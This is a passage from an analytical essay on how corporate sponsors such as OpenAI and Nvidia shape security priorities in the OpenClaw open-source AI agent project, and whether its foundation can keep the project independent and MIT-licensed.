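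Sceptics reply that a donor or employer can steer a project without owning it. There are several examples at OpenClaw. Steinberger runs a team inside OpenAI called Claw Labs, which works on improvements shared by OpenAI and OpenClaw. In his post, he recommends that people using OpenAI's models connect Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because each of the agent's actions is then checked. Nvidia's more secure package comes with Nvidia's models. In both cases, users who want better protection have a reason to choose the donor's or partner's product.

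Company needs also influenced which dangers the team dealt with. "Most of the hardening targets multi-user threats most users never hit," Steinberger writes. The team removed some features and accepted faults for people running OpenClaw on a single computer, because businesses were now using it with many people at once. This was defensible because an attack on a business can expose thousands of customers. But it left hobbyists worse off, and they still have to set up a sandbox themselves, though having one on by default might have helped them most.

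None of this shows that OpenAI ordered anything. Steinberger may think these were the most urgent problems. The foundation also works with more than thirty organisations, several of which compete with OpenAI and would notice obvious favouritism. Maintainers from Red Hat and Tencent could object to it and lead a fork if nobody listened.

A foundation that owns a project's name and sets its licence policy can stop a company from closing the project, but it seldom decides what engineers work on from week to week. The people who pay the engineers have more say in that, and the safety of a program like OpenClaw depends mostly on such everyday decisions. A foundation is therefore best placed to keep the promise of openness. Safety improves when sponsors want it for themselves, as they did when they wanted OpenClaw's flaws fixed, but nothing at PyTorch or OpenClaw obliges them to pay for protecting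 anyone else.

The current version of OpenClaw still honours the project's promise to stay MIT-licensed and independent. Whether the foundation would keep that promise under pressure is untested, because no donor is known to have asked for anything that conflicts with it. Even a small decision could test it. For example, if a rival's model resisted malicious emails much better than OpenAI's, Steinberger would have to decide whether OpenClaw should recommend that model to new users.
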